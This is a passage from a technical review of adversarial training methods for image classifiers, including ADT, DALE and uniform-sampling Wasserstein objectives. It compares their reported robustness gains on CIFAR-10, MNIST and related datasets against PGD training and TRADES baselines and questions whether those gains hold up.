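ADT gained 1.6 to 2.3 points in the last column without losing clean accuracy. The gains under SPSA were nearly as large, so hidden gradients probably don't explain the improvement. Against all the gradient-based attacks, ADT also gained 2.3 to 2.6 points on CIFAR-100 at the same radius and 0.8 to 2.2 points on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, at a radius of 4 levels.

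Dong and colleagues compared ADT with TRADES by putting the TRADES loss inside the ADT objective and training a 34-layer WideResNet. At β = 6, robust accuracy under all their attacks rose from 52.6% to between 53.7% and 54.2%, and clean accuracy rose by up to 0.9 points. At β = 1, robust accuracy rose from 47.8% to between 49.1% and 50.8%.

The advantage over PGD training was much smaller when the baseline used early stopping and a better setting for weight decay, a penalty on large network weights. Dong and colleagues trained this baseline and their own methods with the same settings on the 34-layer network. The table gives ADT's gains under 100-step PGD, in percentage points.

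| ADT version | Gain over the first PGD baseline | Gain over the better-tuned baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Per-image Gaussian | 2.29 | 0.81 |
| Gaussian generator | 1.86 | 0.38 |
| Free-form generator | 1.83 | 0.23 |

On all 10,000 test images, the two generator gains would be significant only if the paired networks' results differed on fewer than about 4% and 1.4% of attacked images, respectively. Results from separately trained networks usually differ on more images than that. The 0.81-point gain could be significant, but Dong and colleagues give only one score per method, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

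ADT's advantage doesn't seem to come from resisting a wider range of attacks, which was its original purpose. The PGD-trained network lost 1.8 points between the 20-step PGD test and the combined test, while the three ADT networks lost 1.6, 1.9 and 2.5, so PGD training had not badly overfitted to its own attack. The overfitting that motivated ADT occurred in one-step training and in feature scattering, which scored 70.9% under 20-step PGD but only 37.4% in the combined test.

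A stronger search for the worst perturbation is not a convincing explanation either. Dong and colleagues used the per-image Gaussian as an attack, with 20 steps and ten draws per step. This attack was slightly more effective than 20-step PGD, but 100-step PGD fooled all four networks in the table more often than the Gaussian attack did, with half as many gradient evaluations.

They suggest that the benefit comes from diversity. Against an ordinarily trained network, samples from the learned distribution were 1.95 apart on average in Euclidean distance, compared with 1.56 for PGD perturbations from different random starts. The larger distance doesn't necessarily mean that the samples covered the ball better, because perturbations near opposite faces of the ball are further apart than perturbations spread evenly through it. If these were CIFAR-10 images at the usual radius, uniformly random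 perturbations would be 1.42 apart on average.

### Langevin sampling with a limit on the clean loss

Robey and colleagues start from the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. They minimize the PGD training loss subject to a limit on the average clean loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\mathrm{CE}(p(x'),y)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(p(x),y)\big]\le \ell_{\max}.$$

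Their algorithm, DALE, replaces the limit with a weight ω on the clean loss. The weight rises while the clean loss is above the limit and falls once it is below. Under assumptions about the network class and how well losses generalize, they show that this approach can also nearly satisfy the limit on new data.

For the inner maximum, Robey and colleagues replace the worst perturbation with the worst probability density on the ball. They give the best density as proportional to

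$$\max\big(\mathrm{CE}(p(x'),y) - m,\ 0\big),$$

where the threshold m sets how much of the ball receives any probability. Wang, Gao and Xie derive the same form for their quadratic penalty. Without a penalty or a bound on the density's size, though, there is usually no best density. If a loss rises steadily from 0 to 1 along an interval, its maximum is 1, but its average under any density is below 1. A density can approach the maximum only by concentrating near the end of the interval. The equivalence with PGD training therefore holds as a limit, whereas any fixed, spread-out density generally solves a softened problem.

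Robey and colleagues set m to zero in their algorithm, which makes the density proportional to the loss. This corresponds to a quadratic penalty whose strength equals the average loss over the ball. This density gives little weight to rare perturbations. Suppose again that the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 in most of the ball and 0.01 in a small pocket. The pocket gets 31% of the density's probability if it fills 1% of the ball, but only 0.004% if it fills a millionth.

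The algorithm's attack searches harder than this density would suggest. Starting from the previous perturbation, it takes the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\log\mathrm{CE}(p(x^t),y) + \sqrt{2\alpha T}\,\xi^t\big)\Big),$$

where $\xi^t$ is random noise from a Laplace distribution. At T = 0 this is exactly PGD, because taking the logarithm of the loss doesn't change the sign of its gradient. At higher temperatures, the noise can reverse a pixel's step if the gradient there is small. The paper's pseudocode omits the sign function, which gives a more standard Langevin sampler. With the sign function, the steps have no general reason to produce the stated density.

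Robey and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against 20-step PGD with perturbations of up to 8 brightness levels, and a four-layer network on MNIST against 10-step PGD with perturbations of up to 0.3.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | MNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.8% | 48.1% | 93.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% | 94.0% |
| MART | 78.9% | 49.8% | 93.5% |
| DALE, clean-loss limit 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% | 94.0% |
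| DALE, limit 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% | 94.3% |
| DALE, limit 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% | 94.5% |

With a limit of 0.8 or 1.0, DALE was more robust than all three standard methods under this attack, and with 0.8 it also had higher clean accuracy. The paper concludes that adjusting ω during training is essential, because fixed weights from 0.1 to 1 gave at most 49.5% robust accuracy. But the network with a fixed weight of 0.1 had higher clean accuracy (86.4%) and higher robust accuracy than DALE with a limit of 0.5.

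The sweep also leaves out ω = 0, probably the most relevant comparison for DALE's best robust score. A network with 82.1% clean accuracy could easily have an average clean loss below 1. If it did, the limit would no longer bind and ω would fall towards zero, so the best score may come from training with almost no clean term.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents the same work but concludes more cautiously that DALE "performs similarly, and in some cases outperforms" leading methods. It also compares DALE and PGD training with equal numbers of attack steps. Each pair of percentages gives clean accuracy and accuracy under 20-step PGD.

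| Attack steps in training | PGD training | DALE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9%, 23.7% | 87.2%, 39.0% |
| 2 | 90.9%, 36.6% | 85.4%, 47.1% |
| 3 | 87.7%, 41.5% | 84.0%, 50.2% |

Larger perturbations could explain these gains, though more attack steps can't. The high clean accuracy of the PGD-trained networks suggests that one or two steps produced only small perturbations. In the 2021 experiments, training with the fast gradient sign method, which also uses one step, gave 40.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD, slightly more than one-step DALE, but only 72.6% clean accuracy. Comparing methods at equal step counts is informative only if each uses a suitable step size. One to three steps also can't be expected to sample accurately from a distribution over thousands of pixel values, so the results provide little evidence about the derived density.

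### Uniform samples and the ∞-Wasserstein objective

Wang, Gao and Xie keep the soft maximum but draw points uniformly from the ball instead of searching for perturbations with gradients. They weight the points by $e^{\ell/T}$, using the multilevel estimate from their Sinkhorn work. For penalties that give no simple formula for the weights, such as the quadratic, they find the weights by binary search. With the KL penalty, they extend the convergence guarantee to smooth nonconvex losses, where the method needs on the order of $\delta^{-4}$ samples to reach a nearly stationary point with tolerance $\delta$.

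Wang, Gao and Xie trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and Kuzushiji-MNIST (historical Japanese characters). They compared the KL version of their method with ordinary training, one-step adversarial training and 15-step adversarial training, which is close to PGD training. Every robust method used a training radius of 0.45. They tested the networks against 15-step projected gradient attacks in the Euclidean and maximum norms, and against random noise. They report that their method had the lowest error rate under every kind of perturbation, with a clear advantage when the perturbations were large.

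These results are surprising at the chosen temperature, T = 0.9. Suppose the loss is linear and the worst perturbation would raise it by 30, with all 784 pixels contributing equally. The soft maximum would then exceed the unperturbed loss by only about 0.21. The multilevel estimate uses about four draws on average and at most 128, so it would hardly ever find a perturbation near the worst one.

Such training should do little more than add random noise, so the baselines may have done badly for another reason, such as the radius. If 0.45 refers to the maximum norm and brightness runs from 0 to 1, an adversary can turn black and white pixels into nearly the same grey, which leaves the network little to learn from. AutoAttack scores and a PGD baseline trained at the standard radius of 0.3 would show whether the advantage is real.

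Uniform sampling is more plausible in problems with few dimensions, because a few random points can cover a region in four dimensions far better than in 784. Wang, Gao and Xie also applied their objective to cart-pole, a control task in which a program moves a cart to balance a pole and sees only four numbers describing their positions and speeds. They trained on the normal task and then changed its physics. When they doubled the pole's mass, the average score was 394 with their method and 188 with ordinary training. When they made gravity five times as strong, the scores were 418 and 271. The comparison doesn't show that the softened maximum beats the exact one, because the baseline was not trained for robustness.

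### Randomness, computation and regularization

Extra computation explains at most part of ADT's gain. The per-image Gaussian takes roughly five times as much computation as PGD training with the same number of steps, because each step averages five draws. But the two generators use one draw per image and still gained 1.6 and 1.8 points over the first baseline in the combined test.

The best evidence on randomness is a test in which Dong and colleagues varied the entropy weight of the Gaussian generator from 0 to 1. A larger weight generally gave a more spread-out distribution and a more robust network, up to a point, after which robustness fell. This suggests that some spread helps, but not that the spread has to be learned. A useful control would be to train on several PGD perturbations of each image, generated from different random starts, or on a single one with a little noise added.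 Either would supply varied perturbations without an entropy term or a second network.

Regularization, meaning training that limits overfitting, fits more of the results. Dong and colleagues measured the sharpest curvature of the loss around 1,000 test images and found it was lower for ADT than for PGD training. A network with a smoother loss could generalize better to new images. Early stopping and weight decay also limit overfitting, which would explain why ADT's gain fell by more than half when the baseline used them. But the network also changed from 28 layers to 34, so the comparison doesn't isolate their effect.

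Papers on other methods built on entropic or Wasserstein objectives report similar benefits. In *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020) draw perturbations from a distribution that favours high-loss points close to each training image. They aim for parts of the loss surface where robustness is stable, and report accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 competitive with or better than that of leading methods.

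In 2025, Liu and colleagues tried to reduce overfitting by modifying the Wasserstein objective to account for statistical error in the training set. They proved that, with high probability, the adversarial loss on new data is no higher than the modified training loss. In their experiments, the new objective significantly reduced the decline in robustness they had found late in ordinary Wasserstein training.

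If these objectives help mainly by limiting overfitting, they should be compared with PGD training and TRADES at each run's best checkpoint, chosen on separate validation images.
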